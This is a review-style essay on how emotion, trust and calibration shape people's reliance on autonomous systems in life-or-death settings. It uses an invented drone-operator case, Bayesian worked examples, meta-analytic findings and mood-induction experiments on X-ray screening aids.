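# Emotion and trust in reliance on autonomous systems when lives are at stake

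## What trust, reliance and calibration mean when lives are at stake

Pilots, soldiers, doctors and rescue workers often act on the output of machines they cannot fully check, such as an autopilot, a program that marks targets in video, or a monitor that warns of a failing heart. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, have asked why people accept or reject this output. Much of their work treats the choice as a judgement of how good the machine is. People also like machines, fear them, feel let down by them, and sometimes hand them decisions that are hard to bear. Such feelings may change how a person uses a machine's advice, whether or not they change the person's opinion of its accuracy.

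In an invented case, a drone operator watches through a thermal camera as a man crosses a courtyard. He is carrying something long, and she thinks he is a farmer with a tool. A program that classifies figures in the image labels him an enemy fighter. If the label is correct, he threatens an approaching patrol, and she has about six seconds to decide whether to fire. She slept badly after a quarrel at home. She is also frightened because she remembers that the same program labeled a boy with a stick as a gunman last week.

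Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the machine's advice or leaving a task to it, whatever one feels about it. The paper connects the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. An operator might trust the program but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it because she has nothing better to go on. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and some define it as the risky act itself. That last definition makes trust and reliance the same thing, so researchers who use it can't ask whether a feeling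 changes one without the other.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well it performs in the situation at hand. Overtrust means trusting it more than its performance warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less. Suppose the program does well by day and badly at dusk, and the operator trusts it moderately at all hours. Her trust is about right on average, but it is too low by day and too high at dusk. Lee and See would say that her trust has low resolution, since large changes in the program's ability produce only small changes in her trust. They used the word specificity for trusting one function of a machine (finding vehicles, say) without extending the same trust to another (telling farmers from fighters). Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who left a faulty navigation system alone for 24 hours until the ship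 ran aground. Their example of undertrust is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other available evidence. The operator would show it if she accepted the label without looking again at how the man walks, even though the picture was still in front of her.

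Affect covers feelings of any kind, including moods, emotions and liking. The operator's bad mood after the quarrel at home is an incidental emotion, because its cause has nothing to do with the machine. Her fear about the boy with the stick is an integral emotion, because the machine caused it. The mood carries no information about the program, but the fear might, since last week's error is one real piece of evidence.

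### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, what they do or how their bodies respond. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, cites a count of more than 30 measures. The most cited is a questionnaire about people's trust in a particular system, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Behavioural measures record how often a person switches the machine on or accepts its advice. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy brief on military AI, describes using scalp electrodes to track anxiety and vigilance, and analysing facial expressions to identify positive and negative emotions. Other researchers record heart rate, the skin's sweat response or eye movements.

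These measures can disagree even when each works as intended. If the operator fills in a questionnaire after her shift, she rates the program over many hours, whereas her keystroke concerned one man in one courtyard. The keystroke also depends on more than her trust, including her workload, her orders and her confidence in what she saw herself. Her heart rate would rise because of the danger to the patrol even if the program were perfect.

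For alarm systems, researchers often call agreeing with an alarm "compliance" and agreeing with silence "reliance", and use "dependence" for the two together. Reliance in the broad sense also covers both. False alarms reduce compliance and missed events reduce reliance in the narrow sense, as Patton notes. A single count of how often someone agreed with the machine can therefore hide a rise in one and a fall in the other.

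People can change how much they rely on a machine without reporting any change in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), participants gave an answer, saw the machine's advice, and answered again. The machine became more reliable over the session for one group and less reliable for the other. People's reliance and final performance followed the change, but their stated trust stayed the same in both groups. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that nobody noticed the change in reliability. An earlier experiment that didn't ask for a first answer had found that trust did change, so committing to an answer beforehand may have altered how people saw the advice. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment around the concern that answering a trust questionnaire changes how much people then rely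 on an AI system. Most of these measures come from the laboratory, and according to *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024), researchers have given little thought to how well they work in operations.

### A benchmark for belief and a threshold for action

We can say that a feeling misled the operator only if we have a standard for what she should have decided. Probability theory provides one for a choice between two options.

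Let *p* be the probability that the operator is right before she sees the label, given everything she knows about who usually crosses that courtyard. Let *q* be the probability that the program is right, whichever kind of man is there, and assume that the two make their errors independently. When they disagree, one of them must be right and the other wrong. The chance that she is right and the program wrong is *p*(1 − *q*). The chance of the reverse is (1 − *p*)*q*. So, having seen that they disagree, she should believe her own answer with probability

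$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)q}$$

Suppose *p* = 0.72. If the program is no better than a coin toss (*q* = 0.5), the formula gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.14) = 0.72, so its disagreement should not change her confidence. If *q* = 0.9, the formula gives 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.252), or about 0.22, so she should now think she is probably wrong. Disagreement should change her mind about which answer is more likely whenever the program is more accurate than she is (*q* > *p*). Agreement from a program that is better than a coin toss should raise her confidence, to *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

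| Program's accuracy (*q*) | Her confidence in her own answer if the program disagrees | Her confidence if it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 (rounded) |

Independence is a strong assumption. If the woman and the program both work from the same blurred picture, they will tend to be wrong in the same cases. Suppose both are right in 68 percent of cases, rather than the 64.8 percent that independence would imply (with *q* = 0.9). Agreement then raises her confidence only to 0.92, while disagreement lowers it to 0.15.

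Whether she should fire depends on both her confidence that the man is a fighter and how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose killing a civilian counts as nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, and let *c* be her confidence. Firing has an expected loss of 9(1 − *c*) and holding fire has an expected loss of *c*, so she should fire only if *c* is above 0.9.

She took the man for a farmer, and a program with 90 percent accuracy marked him as a fighter. She should now believe with probability 0.78 that he is a fighter, but that is below the threshold for firing, so she should still hold her fire. A researcher who counted keystrokes would record that she rejected the advice of a machine more accurate than herself, and might wrongly call this undertrust. Had she taken him for a fighter from the start, the program's agreement would have raised the probability to 0.96, which is above the threshold.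 Agreement from a program with an accuracy below about 78 percent would not have been enough. For a pilot with a missile warning, failing to act may be the worse error. If ignoring a real missile is nine times as bad as dodging an imaginary one, the pilot should act on any probability above 10 percent, and so should often obey an alarm that is probably false.

The operator's quarrel at home changes neither *q* nor how bad each mistake would be, and it changes *p* only to the extent that tiredness makes her less observant. By this standard, any further effect on her choice is an error. Her memory of the boy with the stick ought to lower her estimate of *q*, by an amount that depends on how many correct labels she has seen. Her dread of killing a civilian is harder to judge, because it may be part of why she puts the ratio at nine rather than two, and the mathematics takes that ratio as given.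 An experimenter in a laboratory can fix the accuracies and state how bad each mistake would be, but hardly anyone knows these values in the field, so it is harder to prove there that emotion has distorted a choice.

### Why danger makes calibration hard

People normally learn how good a tool is by using it. This is harder where lives depend on the tool, partly because failures are rare. A program that fails once in a hundred uses has better than one chance in three of getting through a hundred uses without a failure. Someone who has seen only successes cannot tell it from a program that fails once in ten thousand uses, although the difference may mean many lives lost. Test results are of limited help. Konaev and colleagues warned in 2021 that machine learning systems do well in stable test conditions and may fail in new ones, and in war an opponent tries to create conditions in which they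 fail.

Outcomes are also unknown at the moment of choice, and sometimes they are never known. The operator who fires at night may never learn who the man was. If she holds fire and the patrol walks past unharmed, he may have been a farmer, or a fighter who decided not to attack. Without that feedback, nothing corrects her trust or her fear. Research has a similar gap. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of empirical studies, reports that researchers often measured trust as an attitude but seldom measured how reliance changed after a machine's performance got worse.

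People also have little time to check the machine. Six seconds may allow a second look at the picture or a glance at the program's confidence score, but probably not both. Patton expected such pressure to make people rely on the machine however much they trusted it. Three experiments that varied workload gave mixed results. In one, trust and agreement with the machine's alarms both rose with workload. In another, neither trust nor reliance changed, and in a third, people watched the machine less even though they trusted it less.

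Death is also irreversible. Someone can follow a spelling checker's suggestions for a week, count the mistakes and then decide whether to rely on it, but a surgeon or a bomb-disposal technician cannot test a system by letting it make mistakes and counting them. The benchmark of following the odds is sensible over a thousand cases, but it may offer little comfort to someone who will face the case once.

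Finally, the person who decides whether to rely on the system may also be the one who could die. The pilot of an aircraft heading for a hillside is in danger, unlike the drone operator, who sits far from the courtyard. Vulnerability is part of the definition of trust, yet *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction* observes that researchers often overlook it, and a volunteer at a screen has little to lose. The existing evidence on risk can be thin. Pearson et al. (2016) describe an earlier experiment, by Lyons and Stokes, in which people relied more heavily on automation in the riskier scenarios. The experiment had 40 participants and did not measure trust, so it cannot show whether danger made them trust the automation more or only rely on it more.

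### What predicts trust, and what trust predicts

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give the broadest view of what affects trust. They mostly report correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found that trust correlated more strongly with features of the automation (.41) than with features of the person (.16). The difference was much smaller in comparisons between groups or conditions, where automation factors shifted trust by 0.53 of a standard deviation and human factors by 0.49. There were too few results to calculate any effect for environmental factors, which would presumably include danger. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a later analysis of 65 articles, found that the person, the AI system and the context all predicted trust, and that some of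 the predictors had no bearing on how well the system performed.

The newest of these analyses, in Yu's (2025) *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 592 results from 104 articles and corrected the correlations for measurement error.

| What might predict trust in AI | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to technology in general | .65 | .37 to .93 |
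| Influence of other people | .57 | .49 to .65 |
| Human-like qualities of the AI | .32 | .22 to .42 |
| Transparency of its workings | .26 | .21 to .31 |
| Its performance | .24 | .18 to .30 |

Performance has the lowest correlation with trust in this selection, and even .24 may be an overestimate. The correlation was .15 in experiments but .36 in correlational studies, perhaps because people who already trust a system also rate its performance highly. When Yu split the studies by how they measured trust, performance correlated at .28 with attitudes and .14 with behaviour. Older people reported slightly less trust in AI but behaved as if they had slightly more.

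The same analysis provides little evidence about emotion. The average correlation between emotion and trust was .34, but it varied so much between studies that it did not differ reliably from zero, and it fell to .07 when Yu removed one outlying study. Whether feelings affect trust therefore has to be judged from individual experiments. Across all studies, the riskiness of the task had almost no association with trust (.03). The figure was .02 in online studies but .59 in offline studies, where people trusted the AI more when the task was riskier. The interval around .59 runs from .24 to .93, so the estimate is weak evidence by itself. But it is in the same direction as the result of the experiment by Lyons and Stokes, and it is a reason not to apply averages from online studies to a cockpit.

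More trust is not always better. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. The correlation does not show whether the systems deserved that trust. In two articles that Yu included, people who trusted the AI more did worse at the task (a correlation of −.38) because they went along with its mistakes.

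Stated trust is also a weak guide to reliance. Patton collected 25 correlations between how much people said they trusted a machine and how often they followed or used it. The average was .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in behaviour. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants. In the journal version, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) call the correlation quite low. They add that when experimenters made a machine more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. Yu's figure for AI is higher, at .26, with an interval from .04 to .48, but a correlation of .26 still accounts for only about 7 percent of the differences in behaviour. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from the correction for measurement error, which raises correlations.

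These correlations compare different people, and they show that those who trust machines more are only slightly more likely to rely on them. They would miss changes within one person. The drone operator, for example, might rely on the program much less the day after it frightened her than the day before. Trust may be somewhat more closely related to how much people watch a machine than to whether they follow it. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and how much people visually monitored the automation, meaning that those who trusted it more looked at it less. That average comes from two experiments with 41 participants in total.

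## Theories of how feeling enters the decision to rely on a machine

Based on Patton and Yu's averages, stated trust accounts for less than a tenth of the differences in how much people rely on machines. Feeling might account for some of the rest, and psychologists have proposed several ways it could. In some theories, feeling is part of trust itself. In others, it carries over from an unrelated mood or arises when a machine disappoints someone who expected too much of it. Most of these theories were first developed to explain how people trust one another, so applying them to machines requires separate justification.

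### Calculation, category and feeling

Lee and See proposed that people form trust through analytic, analogical and affective processes. Suppose the drone operator has used the labelling program for a few weeks. In an analytic process, she would note that 27 of the 30 labels she could check were right and estimate from this how well the program will do tonight. In an analogical process, she would place the program in a category she already has an opinion about, for example because the army has approved it and a colleague has told her that it rarely gives false alarms. The affective process is her emotional response when the program confirms or violates expectations that she may never have put into words. For example, she feels alarm when the label appears over the man in the courtyard, before she has worked out why.

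Lee and See doubted that people do much of the calculation, since experts in other fields seldom compare all their options consciously. Hearsay alone can change behaviour. In an experiment they cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. Trust based on hearsay is less dependable in emergencies, because a machine's reputation reflects how it behaves in normal conditions and may be a poor guide to how it behaves in abnormal ones.

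Lee and See expected feeling to guide reliance when a full understanding of the machine is impractical. They argued that emotions direct a person's limited attention to whatever departs from expectation, and guide behaviour when rules don't apply and there is no time to reason. The operator can't inspect how the program reaches its labels, no procedure covers every man carrying a long object, and six seconds is too short for a calculation. She still has to act, and she feels alarm immediately. Lee and See also thought that feeling influences calculation more than the reverse. If so, her alarm will affect how she interprets the program's record, while hearing its test score may do little to calm her.

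Some of the evidence that feelings guide decisions comes from studies of gambling. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, keep their memory and reasoning but make poor decisions. In a gambling task, they pursued immediate gains and ignored long-term losses. Healthy participants began to sweat slightly before risky choices, and to avoid them, before they could say that the choices were risky. The neurologist Antonio Damasio explains these results with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions to past outcomes steer later choices.

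A feeling can carry useful information. But gamblers see whether they have won or lost, and the operator may never find out who the man was. A reaction learned from one frightening mistake could make her less willing to rely on a program that is usually right. Lee and See's theory predicts that feeling will affect her reliance, but not whether the effect will be good or bad.

The feeling may also have little to do with the machine's performance. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computers took him away from them. He may have been uneasy because he had lost information, or because he missed a familiar way of working. Either could lower his trust in the new controls, but only the loss of information would be a good reason to trust them less.

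### Judgement and attachment

A different approach divides trust into two kinds. In *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, McAllister (1995) proposed a theory of trust between colleagues and studied 194 managers and professionals. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability, and affect-based trust on the care and concern colleagues feel for each other. Later researchers often use the terms "cognitive trust" and "emotional trust" or "affective trust".

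McAllister expected cognitive trust to come first, because people want to know that a colleague is reliable before they invest more in the relationship. Once an emotional bond has formed, it may no longer depend on cognitive trust. People then assume the colleague means well and explain away lapses. If the same holds for machines, a soldier who has grown fond of a robot should forgive an error that would put off a soldier with no attachment to it.

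The two kinds of trust should also lead to different behaviour. McAllister predicted that people who think a colleague is reliable will check up on him less, and that people who are attached to a colleague will look out for his needs and go out of their way to help. Similarly, people who think a machine is reliable would check its output less. People who are attached to a robot might take a risk to save it from damage, and a researcher would miss this by recording only whether they followed its advice.

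This transfer is difficult because, in McAllister's theory, people become attached when they see that a colleague has chosen to help beyond what the job requires. A machine only does what its makers built it to do and can't return anyone's concern, so by his definition a person's bond with a machine is at most half of emotional trust. The brain may register some of this difference. In a study of cooperation that Lee and See describe, part of the frontal cortex became active when people's partners cooperated, whether the partner was a person or a computer, but a deeper region, the anteroventral striatum, responded only to human partners.

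Trust in machines may also develop in a different order from trust between people. Lee and See point out that new users often have a description of what a machine is for before they have seen it work. In one experiment they cite, such a description gave operators strong faith in the automation from the start, and they formed beliefs about its dependability and predictability later. The colleagues McAllister studied would have developed trust in roughly the opposite order.

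Schreibelmayr, Moradbakhti and Mara (2023) applied the division to AI in *First impressions of a financial AI assistant*, showing 127 people a video of a fictitious banking assistant. Viewers with higher trust described it as more competent, understandable and humanlike, while viewers with lower trust focused on its uncanniness and dangers. Telling people that it would act without waiting for instructions made no difference to their trust. The study shows that judgements and feelings are already mixed before people have seen how well a system performs. It can't show whether unease lowered trust or distrust made the assistant seem uncanny, and the participants had no money or lives at stake.

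A more basic problem is that the usual questionnaires may not measure emotion. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, examined commonly used trust scales and 184 empirical studies and concluded that "affect-based trust" mostly consists of beliefs about a relationship, such as whether the other person will act kindly, and has little to do with moods or emotions. They also cite an analysis of work teams in which the two kinds of trust correlated at .76, so that each accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in the other. They prefer to treat trust as a single willingness to be vulnerable that can have many causes, including a passing mood. If they are right, a study reporting that emotional trust in an AI system predicted reliance may have found that a belief predicted it.

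The division between cognitive and emotional trust may still matter for some choices. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* reports that strong cognitive trust could mostly make up for weak emotional trust when people considered relying on someone, but not when they considered disclosing something to that person. If the same is true of trust in machines, emotional trust should matter little to whether a pilot follows an autopilot, and more to whether a patient confides in a medical program.

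### Mood and unfamiliar tasks

The affect infusion model deals with incidental emotion, such as the drone operator's bad mood after her quarrel. The psychologist Joseph Forgas developed it to explain why mild moods affect some judgements but not others. According to the model, the effect depends on how a person reaches the judgement. If she retrieves an opinion she already holds, or argues towards a conclusion she wants, her mood has little influence. It has more when she must construct an answer from memory and incomplete evidence, because a bad mood brings bad memories to mind. Her mood can also affect her judgement when she takes a short cut by asking herself how she feels about the program, and mistakes feelings left over from the quarrel for feelings about the program.

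Forgas, in *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, argues that trust is especially easily influenced by mood because it always goes beyond the available information. He also says that a bad mood makes people attend more closely to new details, while a good mood makes them rely on what they already know. His evidence comes from experiments on trust between people.

A bad mood may affect an operator's calibration in opposite ways. If it brings bad memories to mind, it should lower her trust in good and bad programs alike. If it also makes her pay closer attention, it should help her tell a good program from a bad one. A tired, irritable operator might therefore trust a good program too little and still be quicker than a cheerful colleague to notice that a bad one is failing. An experiment that tests only one level of program accuracy can't separate the two effects.

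The benchmark from the courtyard shows how large a mood effect would have to be to matter. Suppose the operator is right 72 percent of the time and the program 90 percent, but her mood makes her put the program's accuracy at 70 percent. If she takes the man for a farmer and the program disagrees, she will put her confidence in her own answer at 0.52, when it should be 0.22. She now believes the wrong thing, but she would hold her fire in either case. If she takes him for a fighter and the program agrees, her confidence comes to

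$$\frac{0.72 \times 0.7}{0.72 \times 0.7 + 0.28 \times 0.3} \approx 0.86$$

when it should be 0.96. Her threshold for firing was 0.9, so here the quarrel at home decides whether she fires. Mood could distort many beliefs and still change few actions, because it changes an action only when it carries a belief across the threshold.

The model's prediction for acute danger is unclear. *Facing Sorrow as a Group Unites. Facing Sorrow in a Group Divides* summarises the conditions in which mood should matter most: the task is constructive, detailed information is lacking, and the decision has little personal relevance. The courtyard meets the first two and plainly fails the third. Yet Forgas reports that mood coloured people's explanations of serious conflicts with their partners more than their explanations of minor ones, which is hard to square with the third condition. He also limits his account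 to mild moods, which excludes intense emotions with a definite object, such as fear of an approaching missile. The model predicts more firmly that mood should affect veterans less than novices, because a crew that has drilled its response many times should retrieve it from memory.

### The expectation that machines do not err

A schema is a stored set of expectations about a kind of thing. Someone with a perfect automation schema expects machines not to make mistakes. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who began with this expectation could stop using an automated aid once they found it was imperfect. Under this theory, trust should start high and fall steeply after the first visible error. The fall should be steeper than for a human adviser who made the same error, because people expect other people to make mistakes.

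Trust can fall steeply after an error without any feeling being involved. Suppose two users both think that a program is right 97.5 percent of the time. The first regards all programs as slightly unreliable, and holds her estimate as firmly as if she had seen one error in 40 cases. After one more error, her estimate is 39/41, or about 95 percent. The second thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the program is perfect and a 5 percent chance that it is broken and no better than a coin toss, which also gives 97.5 percent (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5). A single error shows him that the program is broken, so his estimate drops to 50 percent.

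Both users updated their beliefs correctly, and the second user's only mistake was in what he believed at the start. Seeing trust collapse after an error therefore doesn't show that disappointment caused the collapse. To show that, an experimenter would have to measure what people expected beforehand, or change how they feel about the error without changing what they know.

The early evidence that Lee and See review is mixed. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people rejected automated aids more often than human ones, despite saying they preferred automated aids, which fits the schema. Lewandowsky and colleagues had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person. Trust fell quickly in both cases when performance declined, so this experiment showed no sign of a special intolerance for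 machines. Other experiments suggest that unpredictability harms trust more than imperfection does. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance.

Lee and See also describe how trust changes over time. After a fault it moves towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple equation of this type is

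$$T(t) = T^* + (T_0 - T^*)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where *T*₀ is trust at the moment of the fault, *T*\* is the level towards which it moves, and *τ* sets how long the change takes. An equation of this family accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance in Lee and Moray's experiments. If the fault is brief, *T*\* rises again when the machine recovers, and trust follows. A user with the schema might instead lose trust for good after one error. Even that wouldn't settle the matter, because someone who stops using a machine also stops seeing it succeed. Distrust can then last for lack of new evidence, whatever caused it.

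### Performance trust and moral trust

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that the words ordinary people use to talk about trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust and the last two moral trust. People mostly judge machines on performance, but Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that this is not enough for weapons. One targeting system might hit enemy vehicles reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them. Another might hit fewer vehicles because its designers built in limits on civilian deaths. The first deserves more performance trust and the second more moral trust, and a single trustworthiness score would hide that difference. Wood adds that trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that a regular army unit trusts.

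This division differs from McAllister's, because an operator can conclude without emotion that a program takes no account of harm to civilians, and she can be frightened of one that is merely inaccurate. The two kinds of failure should also have different consequences. If the program labels a stick as a rifle, she has reason to lower her performance trust, and a long run of correct labels should restore it. Suppose instead she learns that her superiors falsely told her the program was set to avoid civilian deaths. Every label may have been correct, and more correct labels would not restore the trust she lost.

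It is less certain whether moral trust changes what people do. *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems* (Atkinson, 2015) reports on a project for the US Air Force about benevolence, the belief that an agent means well. Some qualities that matter for trust between people, including competence, predictability and openness, also mattered when people evaluated autonomous systems. Benevolence seemed to depend on seeing the machine as alive and able to act for itself. But the qualities participants called important in the abstract poorly predicted which tasks they delegated, so a person who says she wants an ethical machine may still give the task to a more capable one.

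### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Some philosophers think the study of trust in machines starts from a mistake, because people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it in the full sense. They separate trust from mere reliance by what happens when each one fails. If a climber's rope snaps, she may be hurt and disappointed. If her partner lets go of it to take a photograph, he has betrayed her, because he knew she depended on him and chose to do something else. On this view, betrayal requires a will, which machines lack, so an operator who feels betrayed by a machine has misunderstood what kind of thing it is.

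*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review, argues that people have no basis for expecting machines to understand human values, because machines are not persons, have nothing to gain or lose, and can't feel vulnerable. The review also objects to engineers' habit of replacing vulnerability with risk. A machine's failure can leave its user worried, insecure or disappointed, and a probability of failure leaves out these harms. The review also questions what some experiments have measured when participants report more trust in a robot that they control, since a person who insists on control is refusing the vulnerability that trust requires.

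Feeling betrayed by a machine can affect behaviour even if the feeling is a mistake, just as someone afraid of a harmless spider still jumps. An operator who feels betrayed by a program may switch it off, so any prediction of what she will do must take the feeling into account. Lee and See's definition of trust suits this purpose because it doesn't require the machine to have a will. They also expected people to attribute motives to machines more often as machines gained human characteristics such as speech. People may mind a loss more when it comes from betrayal than from bad luck, a tendency known as betrayal aversion. If they extend it to machines, they could reject a device that is safer than the alternative.

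Another reply is that the operator may be trusting the people behind the machine. Lee and See write that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers. If a contractor hid a known defect, or a commander sent the program into the field knowing that it failed at dusk, then people have betrayed the operator and her anger is not mistaken. On this account, a scandal over one product should lower her trust in everything from the same maker. The evidence in Lee and See's review suggests otherwise, since a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those faults were ordinary malfunctions in simulated plants, with no sign of dishonesty.

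Whether a feeling should change a user's reliance on a program depends partly on its target. A contractor who hid one defect may have hidden others, so anger at the contractor reflects evidence about the program's accuracy. The user's feeling that the program turned against her adds no evidence beyond the program's error.

### What each theory predicts

McAllister and Forgas wrote about trust between people, so the rows on their theories extend them to machines. The last column is mostly inference, since none of these theories is specifically about acute danger.

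| Theory | New user | Just after an error | Under acute danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three processes (Lee and See) | Reputation and stated purpose count most, because the user has seen little performance | Trust falls further if the error is unpredictable, and can recover | Feeling and category outweigh calculation, because time is short |
| Cognitive and emotional trust (McAllister) | Judgements of reliability come before attachment | Attached users excuse the error; others start checking | Attached users may take risks to protect the machine |
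| Affect infusion model (Forgas) | Mood has its largest effect | Mood matters if the user has to think afresh about the machine | Unclear for novices; little effect of mood on well-drilled crews |
| Perfect automation schema | Trust is very high | Trust falls steeply, and further than for a human adviser | No separate prediction |
| Performance and moral trust (Malle and Ullman) | Performance counts most | The effect depends on whether the failure looks like incompetence or disregard for people | Moral trust should matter more if the machine could kill bystanders |
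| Trust only between persons | The user can rely on the machine, but can trust only the people behind it | Disappointment is apt; a sense of betrayal is apt only towards people | No prediction about behaviour |

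## Experiments that change people's mood or measure their emotions

The affect infusion model predicts that a passing mood will influence trust most when a machine is new to its user. In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Merritt (2011) tested this by showing people video clips chosen to put them in a good or a bad mood. The clips presumably came from the works in her reference list, which include *Bambi*, *War of the Worlds*, *Austin Powers* and an episode of *Seinfeld*. The participants then screened X-ray images with advice from a fictitious automated aid. At five points, Merritt measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the aid, and how accurate they judged the aid and themselves to be.

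Happiness raised both trust and liking throughout the task. Early on, liking was the only measure that significantly predicted reliance, and later trust predicted it. Participants' perceptions of the aid's accuracy and their own had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point, though they could still have affected it indirectly by changing trust. Merritt concluded that the decision to rely on a machine may be less rational and more emotional than researchers had acknowledged.

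Fifteen years later, Shirase (2026), a doctoral student whom Merritt supervised at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, looked for similar effects in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*. Shirase tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear in people who used an aid for X-ray screening. None of these emotions was significantly related to trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's propensity to trust, a stable tendency they had before the study, strongly predicted their initial trust.

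### Why the two results might differ

Mood may affect trust, but only slightly. Film clips and similar methods typically shift the intended feeling by about one standard deviation. If each standard deviation of happiness raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations, an experimenter would need about 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a happy group and a neutral one. Five groups of that size would take nearly 2,000 people. With smaller groups, a non-significant result is likely even if the effect is real. Detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would take only about 26 people per group, so Shirase's result is much stronger evidence against a large effect of mood than against a small one.

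The method of analysis could also explain part of the conflict. Merritt used a structural equation model, which estimates several links at once, such as those from happiness to liking and from liking to reliance. If each of these links is a correlation of .3, and mood affects reliance only through liking, the correlation between mood and reliance is .3 × .3, or .09. About 85 people are enough to detect either link, but detecting the overall association takes about 970. If Shirase tested the overall association, both experiments could be right about reliance. This doesn't resolve their disagreement about trust, which Merritt linked to happiness directly. A model with many links and five time points is also more likely to produce a significant result by chance.

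The inductions may have differed in strength. Shirase reports success in inducing "certain emotional states", which suggests that some of the five emotions were not induced. A clip can also produce the wrong emotion. In an unpublished pilot study elsewhere, several students said a scene from *Bambi* meant to make them sad had made them angry. Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) point out that whether an emotion is positive or negative can't by itself explain how it influences unrelated judgements. In their work on trust between people, happy participants trusted an unfamiliar person more than sad participants did, and sad participants trusted that person more than angry ones did.

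Even asking people about their mood may weaken its influence. In 1983 Schwarz and Clore reported that people were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the researchers had first prompted them to attribute their mood to the weather. Someone who has just rated her sadness after a sad film knows the film caused it, and may discount it when she judges the aid. But Merritt measured moods too, so this could explain the conflict only if the questions came at a different time or drew more attention to the film.

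The participants' experience had probably changed as well. Many people in 2026 had used AI systems and had opinions about them, which was much less common in 2011. According to the affect infusion model, such opinions should have weakened the influence of mood. Dunn and Schweitzer likewise found that emotion did not affect trust in a person whom participants already knew. Shirase's finding about propensity to trust fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a general tendency to trust machines could have predicted initial trust in 2011 too. A better test would repeat the experiment and compare people who have a lot of experience with AI to people who have little. If familiarity explains the result, mood should affect trust only in the less experienced group.

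Another possible explanation is that the images may have differed in difficulty. Merritt, Shirase and Foster (2019) measured the difficulty of a set of luggage X-rays with 990 adults and released the set in *Assessment of vigilance performance and/or Reliance on Automated Decision Aids*. People hardly need advice on easy images, so their reliance on it can't change much. If one experiment used easier images than the other, it was less likely to detect an effect of mood on reliance.

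Of the possible explanations, familiarity would matter most outside the laboratory. If it is right, Merritt's result applies to pilots' and soldiers' first days with a system, and Shirase's applies to the rest of their careers.

### Liking, mood and the wider record

Experimental results are more consistent for liking than for mood. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images for guns and knives, with the option of using an automatic screener. The students' trust in the screener and their feelings towards it both significantly affected how much they used it and how they monitored it for errors. Their personality and their confidence in their own ability had no significant effect.

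*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs automated* (2015) describes an X-ray task in which participants received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many ignored both. Among those who took advice, participants who liked the automation more than the person increasingly favoured its advice during the first half of the task. Later, neither liking nor trust predicted whose advice they followed. The experiment supports Merritt's finding that liking matters early, but not her finding that trust replaces it as a predictor later.

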